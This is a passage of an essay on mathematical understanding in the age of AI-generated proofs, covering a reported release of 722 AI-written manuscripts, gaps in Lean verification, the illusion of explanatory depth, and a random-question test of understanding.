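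Thurston had learned this from experience. In the 1970s he proved many theorems about *foliations*, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, even though plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed this partly on how his papers presented the results, which made it hard for others to learn his way of thinking. In later work he put more effort into sharing the ideas and proved fewer of the theorems himself. His foliation results were all proved, and he understood them, but that was not enough to keep the field going.

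### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent.

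OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for some of the results, but it is unclear how many. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42 per cent of the main results. The mathematician Melissa Lee, in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), writes that OpenAI claims to have formalized 300 main results, which is 42 per cent only if each of the 722 manuscripts has one main result. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts, or 22 per cent. Most main results have no Lean proof by Infobae's figure, and neither do most manuscripts by Actu Alt Plus' count.

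OpenAI describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" rather than polished papers, according to Infobae. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company admits results without a Lean proof could have problems, and promises to fix these quickly while keeping the earlier versions public. For an earlier, smaller release, however, OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped to formalize the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

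Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody chose the manuscripts for inspection at random and some of the revisions only clarified statements.

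According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean verification. Other mathematicians had trouble reading the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A senior colleague of Lee's looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about those he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better.

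Some reactions were enthusiastic. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would instantly receive a Fields Medal. His praise is compatible with the complaints, because a theorem can be a great achievement even if the paper that proves it helps nobody. AGMAI, an independent group of nine researchers that advised OpenAI on the release, is concerned about the long-term prospects for "deep human understanding of mathematics". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group sees the release as only a start, since people still need time to understand the results and fit them into the rest of mathematics.

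DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that language models fail the conditions of three accounts of understanding, including Hills's. If he is right, a model does not understand a proof that no person understands either. He also argues that models cannot be members of a group that understands something together, because they cannot recognize that they depend on the other members. The first claim is hard to defend using Hills's list of abilities alone, since a model that explained a proof, adapted it and predicted what would change the result would seem to have those abilities. The argument would have to depend on whether the model really grasps anything when it uses them. This makes little difference to people who want to use a theorem, because they need either the abilities themselves or access to a system that reliably uses them on their behalf.

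By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems. A study of another OpenAI result suggests that the Lean proofs may not match the papers either. In September the same model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

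If so, the theorem still holds, but someone who studies the paper to understand it is relying on an argument that Lean has not checked. Even after months of work, her explanation of the theorem could fail at some step. Verification supports an explanation only if both concern the same argument. Most of this work is still to be done. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October summit of 32 mathematicians, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts in each subject guide the construction of formal libraries.

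### When people only feel that they understand

Someone who prefers error bounds can object that people are bad at telling whether they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated how well they understood a device, wrote a detailed explanation of how it works, and then rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the device had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

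A fluent explanation of an AI system's answer can create the same illusion. In experiments Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people who saw an explanation were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. Si's fact-checkers had the same problem. After weeks of having ChatGPT explain his theory to him, Brooks would very likely have said that he understood it.

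These people lacked the abilities Hills describes, so a defender of understanding can rightly say that they didn't understand anything. But that doesn't help someone who has to decide what to believe, because an illusion of understanding can feel the same to her as real understanding.

People with real expertise also make mistakes. Around 1990 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the main result could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky had every ability on Hills's list for this part of mathematics, yet he remained sure of the theorem until 2013, when he realized that Simpson was right. By then he was already working on computer proof assistants, partly because of errors like this in his own field.

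So the objection is right about assurance. After a check with twenty random vectors, a person's sense that she follows the calculation adds almost no assurance, and if the two conflict she should normally trust the check. But the objection doesn't apply to the other jobs in the table. Heawood could rescue the five-colour theorem because he understood Kempe's method, and the fact that Kempe had also felt sure of it doesn't count against this.

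Readers and mechanical checks also miss different errors. A reader overlooks small slips, such as a wrong sign on page 30, but tends to notice when a result is far too strong or the question makes no sense. A mechanical check catches the wrong sign but does not detect that the question makes no sense, so someone who can use both is less exposed to the errors that each one misses.

### Testing understanding with random questions

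If people can't tell by introspection whether they understand something, someone could test them. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) propose a test for people and machines based only on how well they answer questions. They argue that understanding consists of answering questions well. In the tradition of the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, they hold that two things with the same practical consequences are the same thing, so understanding doesn't depend on anything hidden inside the person or machine.

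Their definition starts with a *scope*, a large set of questions about some subject together with a rule for drawing them at random. Every possible answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 counts as *ridiculous*. Someone understands the subject if two things hold:

1. Her average score over the whole scope reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7.
2. The probability that she gives a ridiculous answer to a random question is negligible, for example below 0.001.

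She may answer "I don't know", and how well that scores depends on the question. It is a terrible answer to 1 + 1 but may be the best one available for a famous unsolved problem. The second condition excludes a system that usually gives brilliant answers but occasionally gives absurd ones, even if its average is excellent.

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so the examiner draws a random sample. The passing grade is easy to test. If someone averages 0.8 over 150 random questions, a standard inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that her true average is at least 0.7. Showing that ridiculous answers are rare takes many more questions. To be 95 per cent confident that they occur less than once in a thousand questions, the examiner has to ask 2,995 questions without getting one.

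Leyton-Brown and Shoham's remedy is to ask for explanations. Suppose a pupil says that 17 × 24 is 408 and explains that she multiplied 17 by 20 and by 4 and added the results. She has in effect also said how she would work out 17 × 36 and 58 × 24. A good explanation therefore covers many questions that the examiner didn't ask, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham show that this can reduce the number needed. They suggest that this is why teachers ask pupils to explain their answers.

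A pupil's explanation lets the examiner ask fewer questions only if the pupil uses the method she describes. A pupil who explains long multiplication usually does it that way, but a language model may not follow the method it explains. The examiner can test for this by drawing a few more questions that the explanation should cover and checking whether the answers agree with it, though this adds back some of the questions that the explanation had made unnecessary.

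In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models understood only very narrow subjects. Models have improved so much since then that this conclusion is weak evidence about current ones. Two limits of the method remain. Because it relies on a sample, it supports only a claim about an average, and somebody has to score the answers. An examiner who can't tell a good answer about foliations from a ridiculous one can't run the test, so she is in the same position as Price with his proof.

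Random questions could expose people's illusions of understanding when a machine can score the answers. Suppose the organizer has read the chatbot's explanation of why no schedule is possible and believes she understands it. A program makes random changes to her list, such as adding a room or dropping one speaker's restrictions, chosen so that a schedule becomes possible in about half the cases. She predicts the outcome each time, and a solver checks her prediction. If she is only guessing, she has about one chance in a million of getting twenty right in a row. If she does no better than chance, the explanation made her confident without helping her understand.

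A reader's understanding of one of OpenAI's new theorems could be tested similarly, by asking her what happens if an assumption is dropped or whether the argument still works in a higher dimension. But these questions may be open problems too, in which case nobody can mark her answers yet.
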